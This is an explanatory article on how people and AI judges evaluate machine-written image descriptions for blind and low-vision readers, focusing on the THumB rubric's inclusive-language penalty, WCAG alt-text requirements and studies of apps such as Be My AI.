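# Inclusive-language and accessibility criteria in human evaluation of image descriptions

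## What image descriptions are for and how they are judged

An image description is a text that conveys what an image shows. Blind and low-vision people ("BLV people" in much of the research) use descriptions in place of images, or alongside what they can see of them. On a web page or in a document, the description is usually alt text, which the author attaches to the image and sighted visitors normally never see. A screen reader, software that speaks on-screen text or sends it to a braille display, reads out the alt text when the user reaches the image. Images often have no alt text. *Creating a More Accessible Internet* (2022), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), cites a study that found alt text on fewer than 6% of English-language Wikipedia images. Elsewhere on the web, some alt text is only a file name or the photographer's name.

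Vision-language models, AI systems that take in images as well as text, can write missing image descriptions in bulk, and they already write the descriptions in several phone apps for blind users. In most evaluations, people judge whether a description is accurate and complete. In some, they also judge whether the wording is respectful to the people in the picture and whether the text is useful to a reader who cannot see the image.

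### One photograph, three texts

Suppose a photo shows two world leaders shaking hands at a summit. What counts as a good description depends on who wants it and why.

Researchers who build captioning programs need large collections of photographs with matching sentences to train and test them. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues gathered about a million such sentences from workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. They told the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, write at least eight words and give nobody a proper name. A caption for the handshake written to those rules might read: "Two people in dark suits shake hands in front of a row of flags." That sentence is a target for a program that has only the picture to go on, and isn't meant to inform anyone about the summit. Some datasets also have rules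 about what to call the people shown. Writers for *Crossmodal-3600* (2022), a multilingual dataset, were told to use the most informative word available, such as "girl" rather than "child" or "person", so they had to judge a child's gender from the picture.

(The word "caption" is a nuisance. Bernardi, Cakici and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Description Generation from Images*, reserve it for text that adds what the picture cannot show, such as its history or its personal meaning, and they would call the sentence about the dark suits a description. The COCO team called it a caption anyway, and many AI researchers do the same.)

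On a news page, a photograph's alt text needs to name the people shown. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the main technical standards for the web, gives an example in *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, its explanation of the rule on alt text. For a photograph in a story about a summit, W3C suggests alt text on the pattern of "President X of Country X shakes hands with Prime Minister Y". The alt text omits the suits and flags because the story is about who met whom.

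A blind person who points a phone at a newspaper photograph has some reason for wanting it described, but the app doesn't have that information. Be My AI, a feature of the app Be My Eyes, therefore gives a long description and then takes questions. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed 11 blind users of Be My AI and found a median of three turns per conversation, with one running to 21. Users' messages were typically a tenth as long as the replies. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people a similar app for two weeks and collected 551 diary entries. In 375 of them (68%), the user asked a follow-up question, typically about a less obvious detail or to have some text read out word for word. The answer to such a question may be the text the user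 most needs. The opening descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, yet about 22% of the follow-up answers were wrong. The app ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may well make fewer errors. Still, an evaluation of the opening descriptions alone would have missed most of the problems in this study.

### What the web standard requires

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are W3C's rules for accessible websites. The current version, 2.2, is a W3C Recommendation, meaning a finished standard, and also an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — W3C Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2025). Criterion 1.1.1, which covers images, is at Level A, the most basic of three levels. It requires, with a few exceptions, that any non-text content "has a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose". Web authors should mark purely decorative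 images so that screen readers skip them. An image that works as a button needs a name that describes what the button does. A work of art, whose effect words cannot fully capture, needs text that at least identifies it. W3C's list of common failures includes a missing alt attribute and alt text that is only a file name or a placeholder.

The key word is "purpose". W3C's explanation uses the handshake a second time, on a website about the fine points of diplomatic relationships. There the short alt text includes a date, and a second, longer text describes the room and the leaders' expressions and identifies the other people present. The same picture needs different text because the context has changed, meaning the page, post or purpose in which a reader encounters the image.

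Neither the criterion nor W3C's explanation of it contains a rule on how to describe people. The example names the leaders by office and country and leaves out their looks. Whether alt text should mention a person's skin color, gender or wheelchair, and in what words, is up to the author, so alt text can meet the standard and still insult the person in the photograph. It is unclear whether the next version will change this. W3C (2026), in its September 10 working draft of WCAG 3.0, asks that text alternatives "convey the equivalent purpose to the image", and the draft's requirements for images also include nothing about people. W3C expects to work on the draft for several more years. AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* puts the final version no earlier than 2028, with version 2.2 staying in use alongside it.

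### Ways of judging a description

When Bernardi and colleagues surveyed the field, the most common method was direct rating. People see an image and its description, then rate on a scale how far they agree with a statement about the description. The statements in the studies they reviewed were that the description is accurate, grammatical, relevant or creatively constructed, contains nothing incorrect, or seems human-like. None concerned the feelings of the people depicted or the needs of someone who could not see the image.

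Direct rating gets harder as descriptions get better. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, began by asking people to score long machine-written descriptions from 1 to 5, and found that the raters were inconsistent. Nearly every description covered the main content, so raters had little to separate a 3 from a 4. The team switched to pairwise choice, in which the rater sees two descriptions of one image and picks the better. From 6,522 such choices they worked out a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

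$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Equal strengths mean even odds, and a lead of 1 means winning about 73% of the time. The procedure finds the strengths that best fit the recorded choices. Pairwise choice is easier for raters, but it only ranks descriptions and doesn't measure how good each one is, so one description still wins even if both contain an insult.

A rubric is a written set of criteria, with a scale and rules for each. *THumB*, a rubric for image captions, includes a criterion for inclusive language. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026) has an alt text rubric for figures from human–computer interaction research, with eight criteria that add up to a maximum score of 32. A criterion can instead be a penalty, which takes points off for a fault, or a gate, a condition the description must meet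 whatever its other scores.

Human evaluation is slow (Cheng and colleagues' raters took 142 seconds per choice on average), so researchers also score descriptions with software. A reference-based metric compares the description with sentences that people have written for the same image. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts how many of the description's words, and runs of up to four words, also occur in those references. If the reference is "Two men in suits shake hands", then "Two people in suits shake hands" and "Two men in suits shake fists" each match on five words of six. A harmless change and a bad error therefore score the same when BLEU uses one reference and counts only single words. Counting longer runs and adding references help, but people vary a great deal in how they describe a picture. When Chen and colleagues scored one human-written caption per image against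 five others, BLEU for runs of up to four words was 0.217 out of 1. The references also tend to reflect the preferences of the sighted people who wrote them.

A referenceless metric needs no such sentences and scores the description against the image itself. According to Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, the best-known example is CLIPScore. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text from the web, to turn the image and the description into two lists of numbers. The score reflects how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The page around the image doesn't affect the score, so an alt text for the handshake would score the same in the news story as on the diplomacy site.

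An AI judge is a language or vision-language model that someone has prompted or trained to score descriptions. Some judges use references, such as CLAIR, which Sarto and colleagues' survey describes as comparing a caption with human-written ones without using the image. Others, such as FLEUR in the same survey, use the image and need no references. The instructions can be as loose as a human rater's or much more specific. One prompt in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) has the judge grade a caption from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("excellent") for accuracy, detail and relevance to the image. The prompt in *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) has the judge mark a caption true or false against a list of requirements for that one image. If the requirement is to identify the car as red, "a blue car" fails, and so does "a car is parked". That judge is given only the caption and the list, so its verdicts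 depend on the choices of whoever wrote the list.

### Precision, recall and agreement

Whichever method they choose, evaluators mostly care about precision and recall. Precision is how much of what a description says is true of the image, and recall is how much of the image's important content the description covers. The instructions for one early dataset, which Bernardi and colleagues reproduce, show the difference with a photograph of a white dog in a red hat. "The dog is angry because he is hungry" fails on precision because it is speculation. "The dog." is true, but it fails on recall because, according to the instructions, it could describe any picture of any dog.

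In principle, precision and recall can be calculated by counting. A description that makes five statements, four of them true, has a precision of 0.8. If the image has ten important features and the description covers four, its recall is 0.4. Cardia, Angileri and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains*, report a study that did roughly this for science images, splitting each description into small pieces and marking whether each piece was correct and whether it was useful to BLV readers. More often, a rater reads the description and gives an overall mark. Either way, someone has to decide which features are important, and recall depends mostly on that decision. Cheng and colleagues, who call their version of recall "informativeness", attribute disagreements among their raters to differing views on which parts of the image to stress, not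 to mistakes.

How much did those raters disagree? On 400 pairs that different people judged, their agreement was 0.782. That sounds high until one recalls that two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If Cheng and colleagues' raters picked the left and right descriptions about equally often, $p_e$ was about 0.5, and their agreement of 0.782 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.56.

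The correction bites hardest when one label is rare, which is likely to be the case for disrespectful wording. Say two raters each check 100 descriptions for a disrespectful phrase, with these results:

| | Rater B: fault | Rater B: no fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: fault** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A: no fault** | 5 | 85 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 descriptions, so $p_o = 0.90$. Each rater finds a fault in 10% of the descriptions, so by chance they would both say "fault" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both say "no fault" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. That makes $p_e = 0.82$, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had found faults in half the descriptions, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. The lower figure is fairer here because the raters agreed on only five of the 15 descriptions in which at least one of them saw a fault.

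### The people shown and the reader

Inclusive language and accessibility concern different people, though they are often grouped under one heading. Inclusive language avoids demeaning, stereotyping or wrongly labelling the people described. Accessibility is about how useful the description is to its readers, including blind readers.

Suppose President X in the handshake photograph uses a wheelchair. On a news page, the alt text "Two people at an official event" would be accurate, and nobody in the photograph could object to it, but it doesn't tell a screen reader user who the people are or what they are doing. It passes on inclusive language and fails on accessibility. A fuller description might read, "President X of Country X, who is confined to a wheelchair, shakes hands with Prime Minister Y of Country Y. Both are smiling." This passes on accessibility because it gives the names, the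 event and the mood, which the story calls for. But many wheelchair users object to "confined", since the chair lets them get about, so the description fails on inclusive language. Changing the phrase to "who uses a wheelchair" fixes this without changing the facts, so a rater who checks only precision and recall would see no difference between the two wordings.

If a rubric has one mark for both qualities, these two descriptions could well get the same score for opposite reasons, and whoever has to improve them would not know what to fix. Fixing one problem can also make the other worse. Leaving out the wheelchair removes any risk of describing it badly, but it also withholds from blind readers something that every sighted reader can see. Much of the argument is over whether to use appearance language or identity language. Appearance language covers what is visible, such as skin tone, a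 hairstyle or a white cane. Identity language describes who someone is through a race, gender or disability label. "A man with a white cane" mostly reports what is visible, though "man" is already a judgment. "A blind man" also infers a disability from the cane.

The people shown in images and the people who read the descriptions overlap. Blind people appear in photographs and read descriptions of photographs of blind people. A screen reader user may also use a wheelchair, be Black, or be transgender, and so may belong to a group that a description mislabels. When a blind woman points her phone at a mirror to ask how she looks, she is both the person shown and the reader.

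## A rubric with an inclusive-language penalty: THumB

THumB (Transparent Human Benchmark) is a rubric for image captions that takes points off for disrespectful wording. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues designed it in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021) because they distrusted the human ratings that researchers were using to check automatic metrics. The raters, typically crowdworkers, had scored captions largely at their own discretion, so it was hard to tell why one caption had earned a 3 and another a 4. The ratings also covered only fairly old systems, from around 2015. THumB ties scores to written rules, and Kasai and colleagues released all their scores for others to reuse.

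### How THumB scores a caption

The team drew 500 photographs at random from the test portion of COCO. Each photograph had five captions, one by a crowdworker and one from each of four captioning systems: Up-Down, Unified-VLP, VinVL-base and VinVL-large. All four systems detect the objects in a picture and then generate a sentence about them. Four of the paper's authors scored all 2,500 captions. Two were native English speakers, one was a graduate student in linguistics, and none was color blind or had low vision.

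The THumB researchers wrote the rules while scoring the captions for the first 50 photographs, then applied them to the other 450. The raters saw the captions for each photograph in shuffled order and didn't know which system had written each one. One rater scored the captions, and another checked the scores and changed any that seemed wrong.

Each caption gets a score from 1 to 5 for precision (*P*) and another for recall (*R*). The total is their average, minus any penalty points for fluency (*F*), conciseness (*C*) and inclusive language (*I*):

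$$\text{Total} = \frac{P + R}{2} - (F + C + I)$$

A precision score of 4 is for small problems, such as calling a red suitcase pink or stating something that the picture neither confirms nor contradicts. To score recall, the raters often asked themselves what picture the caption would lead them to imagine. Recall is low if the caption could fit many pictures very unlike the real one. Calling an otter "a small animal" is accurate but lowers recall, because "an otter" is more specific.

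A factual error lowers only the precision score. Raters mentally correct the error before they score recall, so that the caption isn't penalized twice. For example, a caption that describes an otter as a dog but is right about the beach and the two pink and yellow frisbees gets 3 for precision and 5 for recall, a total score of 4. "There is something on something" contains no errors, so it gets 5 for precision, but it gets 1 for recall, a total score of 3.

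The fluency rules set a penalty for each of eleven kinds of error, from 0.1 for "a otter" to 0.5 or more for a broken sentence. Kasai and colleagues first scored fluency from 1 to 5, like precision and recall, but changed it to a penalty because nearly every caption was fluent. An overly repetitive caption loses 0.5 for conciseness. Without this penalty, a system could raise its scores by describing every detail in the picture.

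The inclusive-language rule is much shorter. It deducts 0.5 points for a subjective comment on someone's appearance, such as "very pretty girl", and 2 points for "more severe problems", with "beautiful breasts" as the example.

### What a remark about looks costs

One of the photographs shows a woman selling doughnuts. The table lists three captions with the raters' scores, plus an invented one that adds "very pretty" to the crowdworker's caption.

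| Caption | Written by | P | R | Fluency | Inclusive language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man standing in front of a display of donuts. | Up-Down, Unified-VLP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A woman standing behind a counter at a donut shop. | VinVL-large | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Woman selling doughnuts with doughnut stock in the background. | Crowdworker | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Very pretty woman selling doughnuts with doughnut stock in the background. | Invented | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

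The crowdworker's caption averages 5 for precision and recall and loses 0.3 for fluency, for a total of 4.7. Adding "very pretty" doesn't change what the caption covers, but it incurs another 0.5 penalty and lowers the total to 4.2. That is still higher than the 4.0 for VinVL-large's caption, which doesn't comment on the woman's looks but omits that she is selling the doughnuts.

Because the total averages precision and recall, losing one point on either also lowers it by 0.5. On another photograph, VinVL-large lost one point of precision for saying a little girl was on a couch when the picture didn't make that clear. Calling her very pretty would have lowered the total by the same amount. A duplication such as "a display case of donuts and doughnuts" also loses 0.5, for fluency.

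The 2-point penalty is much heavier, equal to dropping from 5 to 1 on precision. But if the crowdworker had made a remark about the doughnut seller's breasts, the caption would still have scored 2.7, ahead of the 2.5 for the caption that calls her a man. An otherwise perfect caption with such a remark gets 3, the same as "there is something on something". THumB has no criterion that a caption must pass, so good precision and recall can always make up for some disrespect.

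In THumB, calling a woman a "man" is a precision error, like describing two frisbees as three. This is reasonable, since a wrong gender is a false statement and penalizing it under inclusive language too would count one mistake twice. But a system that repeatedly got people's gender wrong would lose precision points and receive no inclusive-language penalty for it. The raters also had to judge gender from the photograph, since they could not ask the person in it.

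### How little the rule covers

Both examples in the inclusive-language rule are remarks about looks, and the rule doesn't mention race, disability, age or poverty. A rater who saw "confined to a wheelchair" would have to decide alone whether the phrase was a subjective comment on appearance, a "more severe" problem or no problem at all. A guess at someone's nationality might lose a point of precision because the picture can't confirm it, but escape the inclusive-language penalty. This is odd in a rubric that was meant to leave less to the rater's discretion and that specifies a 0.1 deduction for writing "tv" in lower case.

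This is probably because the team wrote rules for the problems they encountered. They say they added the penalty after finding captions that departed substantially from inclusive language. The first version of the paper, from November 2021, cites no source for the rule. A later version cites the linguist Emiel van Miltenburg's 2020 study of how well image description systems describe people.

A short paper by the same researcher from the same year, *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, 2020), bears on where such wording comes from. Van Miltenburg argues that the crowdworkers' sentences used to train and score captioning systems aren't good enough for either purpose. Crowdworkers often speculate about what a picture shows, even when the instructions forbid it. Van Miltenburg attributes this to a lack of context, because it is hard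 to describe a picture without interpreting it, and interpreting it often means filling in what is missing. The instructions also don't say what the descriptions are for, and workers who wrote German descriptions for one dataset discussed that question on online forums.

Van Miltenburg's paper proposes detailed guidelines based on both what visually impaired users want and what people actually write about others in pictures. Software could then check descriptions against the guidelines, perhaps as they are being written. THumB used a simpler method, in which four sighted researchers agreed on two examples and a penalty for each.

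### The results, and the column of zeros

These are the average scores over the 500 photographs:

| Captions by | P | R | Fluency | Conciseness | Inclusive language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 4.82 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 4.56 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.21 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.06 |
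| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.014 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.88 |

The main finding was that people wrote better captions than machines, especially on recall. The metrics of the time mostly ranked the machine captions higher. On CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with human-written references, the crowdworkers scored 111.5 and VinVL-large 141.8. One photograph shows a broken fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow. The machine captions left out the rainbow, and one of them scored 205.2 on CIDEr, while the human caption that mentioned it scored 120.5. But in their 2025 comparison, Cheng and colleagues found that leading models such as GPT-4o match or even surpass people at detailed description.

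The inclusive-language column is misleading about the crowdworkers, because it suggests that neither people nor machines wrote anything disrespectful. In an appendix, Kasai and colleagues report that they often found subjective adjectives such as "cute", or words that were not inclusive, in COCO's human-written captions. They suspect that workers were padding their sentences to reach the eight-word minimum. To measure how well a person does with reasonable effort, the researchers drew a new human caption for the 13% of photographs (about 65) whose first caption would have scored below 4.0.

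That cutoff removed the captions with the worst wording, because a caption with a 2-point penalty can't score above 3. It also removed captions with a 0.5 penalty unless their precision and recall averaged at least 4.5. The paper doesn't report how many of the 65 were replaced for their wording and how many for being vague or wrong. Redrawing was a sensible way to estimate what careful people can do, but it means the human scores show almost nothing about how often crowdworkers write disrespectful captions.

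Replacing the discarded captions also inflated the crowdworkers' total, since the machines' bad captions were not replaced. The effect is probably too small to overturn the result. The crowdworkers led VinVL-large by 0.31, and with 13% of captions replaced, the discarded ones would have had to score about 2.4 points lower on average than their replacements to account for the whole lead.

The four systems' zeros need another explanation. Their captions are mostly bland, such as "A man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court", and offer no opinion of the man's looks. Captioning systems of that generation tended to produce the most typical sentence for a picture, and compliments are probably too rare in the training captions to appear in it. Today's models write whole paragraphs, with many more chances to comment on the people shown, so a zero from 2021 is weak evidence that they would avoid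 such comments.

Rounding may also hide a few cases. The paper reports fluency to three decimal places but inclusive language to only two, so 0.00 could be any average penalty below 0.005, or less than 2.5 points in total over 500 captions. Each 0.00 could therefore include up to four remarks like "very pretty", or one like "beautiful breasts".

### A slip in the conciseness column

The average conciseness penalty for crowdworkers' captions is 0.02 in the table, but according to the text only two human-written captions lost points for conciseness, at 0.5 each. That averages 0.002 over 500 captions. To get 0.02, the raters would have had to penalize 20 captions by 0.5 each.

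The total supports the text's figure of 0.002. Precision and recall average 4.585, and subtracting 0.019 for fluency leaves 4.566. Subtracting another 0.002 gives 4.564, which rounds to the 4.56 in the table, while subtracting 0.02 instead gives 4.546, which would round to 4.55. The 0.02 is most likely missing a zero. The 2021 version and the later one have the same figure.

The slip is harmless, since 0.018 points do not change the ranking. But the penalty columns in THumB are so close to zero that a tenfold error in one of them can go unnoticed.

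### How averaging dilutes the penalty

Suppose a captioning system did make disrespectful remarks. If a share *f* of its captions each lose *d* points, its average total falls by *f* × *d*. With 500 captions, that works out as follows:

| Share of captions with a fault | Number out of 500 | Drop in the average at 0.5 points each | Drop in the average at 2 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
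| 2% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 8% | 40 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Kasai and colleagues report a 90% confidence interval for each total, which is ±0.04 for three of the four systems. A system that called a person "very pretty" in one of every 50 captions would lose 0.01, well inside that margin. It would have to do so in 8% of its captions to lose 0.04, which is also the gap between VinVL-large and VinVL-base. Severe cases are more worrying, because ten captions out of 500 with a remark like "beautiful breasts" would be a scandal for any company that shipped the system but would lower its average by the same 0.04.

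These percentages are of all captions, and many COCO photographs show no people. Some of the paper's own examples show broccoli or a cat in a suitcase. If half the photographs showed no people, a fault in 8% of all captions would be a fault in 16% of the captions about people.

A larger sample would help a little by narrowing the intervals. Because every system described the same photographs, a paired comparison (subtracting one system's score from another's on each photograph) could also detect smaller differences than the separate intervals suggest. Neither change affects the size of the drop, so an average total would still rank a slightly more accurate system that occasionally insults people above a slightly less accurate one that never does. Anyone who cares about the insults is better off counting them separately or treating them as a pass/fail criterion.

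Kasai and colleagues note that users can change the weights to suit their purpose. For example, a social media company might value recall over precision to make captions more engaging. Readers can reweight the precision and recall columns, but reweighting the inclusive-language column has no effect because its values are zero.

### Agreement, for two columns out of five

For the 450 photographs scored after the rules were settled, Kasai and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall. Both are high, but the second rater started from the first rater's scores and changed them only where necessary. People who check someone else's work tend to let borderline scores stand, so two raters working separately would probably have agreed less. A third rater also reviewed 100 random captions and changed none of the scores.

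The paper gives no kappa for the three penalties. For inclusive language, kappa would have meant little, because faults are so rare that a single disagreement, such as one over the word "cute", could change it by a tenth. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of the 2,500 captions, and five of these are the same. They agree on 99.6% of all captions, and kappa is 0.50. If six were the same, kappa would be 0.60.

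Nobody knows how reliably people can apply THumB's inclusive-language rule. To find out, someone would have to collect captions with many doubtful phrases and have several raters judge them independently. The 65 discarded captions would have been a good place to start.

### What later researchers kept

Later work has used THumB both as a scoring method and as a dataset, and has tended to omit the inclusive-language penalty.

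Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs Are Multilingual Annotators for Sequence Generation Tasks*, tested whether GPT-4 could produce good Korean training captions. They trained one captioning model on captions that GPT-4 had written from English originals and another on a machine-translated dataset. Three native Korean speakers, all student volunteers with engineering backgrounds, then rated 100 captions from each model. They scored precision, recall and the fluency penalty, which the paper describes as the components of the THumB score. The model trained on GPT-4's captions scored 4.64, and the other scored 4.17. Both totals are just the average of precision and recall minus the fluency penalty.

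The omission matters more here than it might elsewhere. In their ethics statement, Choi and colleagues warn that GPT models may be biased and say that a human supervisor is still essential to check for biased expressions. They had three human raters reading the output of both models, and a rubric with a place to record such expressions, and didn't use it. (The raters' own averages ranged from 4.21 to 4.58. That spread of 0.37 is far larger than anything a few 0.5 penalties could have produced.)

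Oi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models*, cite THumB among the sources for their own criteria, which are correctness, completeness, clarity, fluency and conciseness, but not inclusive language. Five expert annotators rated captions and other texts by vision-language models from 1 to 5 on each criterion, giving 18,000 scores. The team had examined 100 model outputs beforehand and judged the five criteria adequate, but a rare fault may not turn up in 100 outputs. Most of the fluency scores were 5, yet Oi and colleagues argue for keeping fluency because without it a correct but badly written text could score high. The same reasoning would have justified a criterion for respectful wording.

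Metric designers use THumB scores to test their metrics. In *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction*, Maeda, Kurita and colleagues (2024) have a vision-language model list the objects in a picture, with their features and relationships, and then use the list to grade a caption from 0 to 100. On the machine-written captions in THumB, the grades had a correlation of 0.54 with precision, 0.08 with recall and 0.45 with the total, where 1 is a perfect match. Maeda and colleagues describe the total as covering overall quality, including fluency, inclusive language and conciseness.

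The THumB formula includes a penalty for non-inclusive language, but in the data the penalties are so close to zero that the total is almost exactly the average of precision and recall. A metric could therefore match the total almost perfectly without reacting to disrespectful wording. A strong correlation with the total is good evidence that a metric tracks accuracy and coverage, but it is no evidence that the metric tracks respectful wording.

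### Caption rubrics since 2025

Recent caption rubrics have become longer and more specific, but they don't score respectful wording. *VELA* (2025), a method for evaluating long captions, has a language model grade relevance and fluency from 1 to 5, using separate prompts that tell it to ignore everything else. *RubiCap* (2026) automatically generates new pass-or-fail criteria for each image, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. It has several "teacher" models caption the image, extracts the points that at least half of them agree on, and writes criteria for those that a weaker model's caption lacks. A criterion about respectful wording could arise only if the teachers' captions happened to reveal such a fault, and a stereotype shared by most of the teachers would become part of the standard.

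*Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) gives its AI judge stricter instructions not to penalize anything the rubric doesn't cover, and not to mark down style unless a criterion requires it. This makes the scores more consistent, but it also means a caption can describe someone in insulting terms and still pass every item.

Two other recent rubrics focus on the audience. *ADx3* (2026), on audio description (spoken narration of what happens in a video), has a 1-to-5 criterion called "Appropriate" for whether the language, detail and style suit the audience and the type of video. An instructional video, for example, needs narration that lets the listener follow the steps. The criterion doesn't cover the people on screen. The alt text rubric in *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* covers the figure's type,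 core message, key trends and context, which suits research figures.

*Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) includes a rubric that scores respect, but in images rather than descriptions. A model generates the images to accompany simplified text for people with cognitive disabilities. The rubric's "Ethics" scale, which runs from 0 to 20, rates whether the image shows people in a "fair, respectful, and inclusive way". It carries as many points as the scale for how well the image matches the text, a far larger share than THumB gives to wording.

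Researchers mostly measure bias in captions across groups of pictures, separately from any score for the individual caption. *LOTUS* (Hirota, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on detailed captioning, and NVIDIA's web page for the ranking lists gender bias separately from caption quality and from risks such as hallucination. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large set of web images and their texts, compares how positive the captions are for different gender and racial groups and how often they contain crime-related words, though some of those words are harmless, for instance when they appear on a sign in the picture. The comparison can show that captions for one group are more negative in tone than for another, which a rater looking at one caption at a time could not see, but it can't show whether a particular caption is demeaning.

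Some experimental evidence supports keeping the two measurements separate. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) varied the example captions in a model's prompt and measured caption quality and gender bias. Bias changed substantially, but average CLIPScores, which were between 25 and 35, changed by at most 0.67. BLEU varied somewhat more for certain models, but its changes didn't track the size or direction of the changes in bias.

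## Finding out what blind and low-vision readers need

THumB's raters could see every photograph whose captions they scored. They could check whether a caption was true, but they could not tell how useful it was to someone who had only the caption. To write a criterion for usefulness, an evaluator has to find out what readers want from a description and turn each want into a question that a rater can answer. For example, the complaint "It goes on too long" can become "Does the reader have to listen to anything unnecessary before reaching the answer?", provided the rater knows what the reader wanted to find out.

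Asking people whether a description helped is unreliable. In a study of Be My AI led from the University of Maryland, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues had 11 blind adults use the app to look for the exit door of a room and give one-word feedback on its replies. Eight gave positive feedback, though some of them had not found the description helpful enough, and one woman answered "helpful" although she had not located the door from the app's replies alone. The researchers suspect that people wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing. It was more revealing to record which questions people asked next, when they took another photo and when they gave up.

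### From too few words to too many

In 2020, automatic descriptions tended to leave too much out. Facebook labelled pictures with lists such as "This image may contain: a person, shoes, a tree". One blind reader jokingly asked whether the person was wearing only shoes, and Stangl and colleagues (2020) used the remark in the title of their paper, *"Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?"* They interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about images from seven kinds of source: news sites, social networks, shops, employers' websites, dating sites, office software and e-publications.

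Microsoft Research's *Alt text that informs*, a summary by the research team, has a table of which details people wanted from which source. They wanted three things everywhere: which people are present, what any text in the picture says, and what the objects are. In six of the seven sources they wanted to know what people were doing. Weather mattered in four, while lighting, eye color and tattoos each mattered in only one. The same photograph of a person might need its setting described in a news story and the person's looks described on a dating site. (Some participants also wanted race and gender on certain sites, a harder matter that the next section takes up.)

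A mark in that table means only that at least one of the 28 people asked for the detail. The table is therefore a good list of things to consider, but a rubric writer can't use it to decide how many points each is worth. It also leaves out the reader's purpose. *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* (Stangl and colleagues, 2021), also based on interviews with 28 people, added this by pairing the source of an image with the reader's goal. One person may look at a jacket on a shop's page to buy it, and another may want to know whether it is like the one a friend has lost.

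Later work supports the main finding. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel tested a browser extension that gives the vision-language model GPT-4V the text of the web page along with the image. Blind and low-vision participants judged the resulting alt text better and more relevant than alt text written from the image alone (cited in Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles, 2025, *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models*).

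The complaint now is about too much detail, though. During ten days of everyday use in the Maryland study, people entered a median of 10 words per conversation and received a median of 160. One participant compared asking for less detail to dealing with someone who is "long-winded". The 2020 table is still useful as a list of what might belong in a description, but a description that includes everything on it is too long.

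### What the reader was about to ask

When the Maryland researchers ran their study, Be My AI didn't let users send a question with their first photo. Six of the 11 participants called this a serious limitation. One, who had been looking for her keys, pointed out that she has a question in mind before she takes a picture.

Participants in the study first tried the app on five set tasks in the lab, such as finding a box of soup. They then used it in daily life for ten days. Finally, they and the researchers went over their conversations with the app. The everyday stage produced 363 conversations. Users stopped after the first description, without typing or dictating anything, in only 38 (10%), and nearly all of those users had what they wanted. People asked for more description in about 40% of the conversations and asked the app to read out text in about 20%.

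These figures come from 11 people whom the researchers had taught several ways of steering the app and had told to experiment, so they may have asked it more than they normally would. The study probably understates how annoying a slow answer can be, because 85% of the conversations took place when the user wasn't in a hurry. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), another study of Be My AI, similarly found that the app had trouble identifying what users intended, and that users made up for this by prompting it or turning to other people.

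Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles tested whether software could guess what a blind person would ask about a photograph. They used VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, each with the question the person asked about it. They set aside 92 photographs for testing and kept 491, with their questions, for their program to search. For each test photograph, the program found the four most similar photographs among the 491 and passed their questions to Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guide to what people tend to ask. The model then described the test photograph without being given the real question. For comparison, it also described each test photograph without any past questions.

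Three researchers then checked whether each description answered the real question:

| | With past questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Description answered the real question | 70 of 92 (76.1%) | 58 of 92 (63.0%) |
| Researchers preferred this description | 54.3% | 20.7% |

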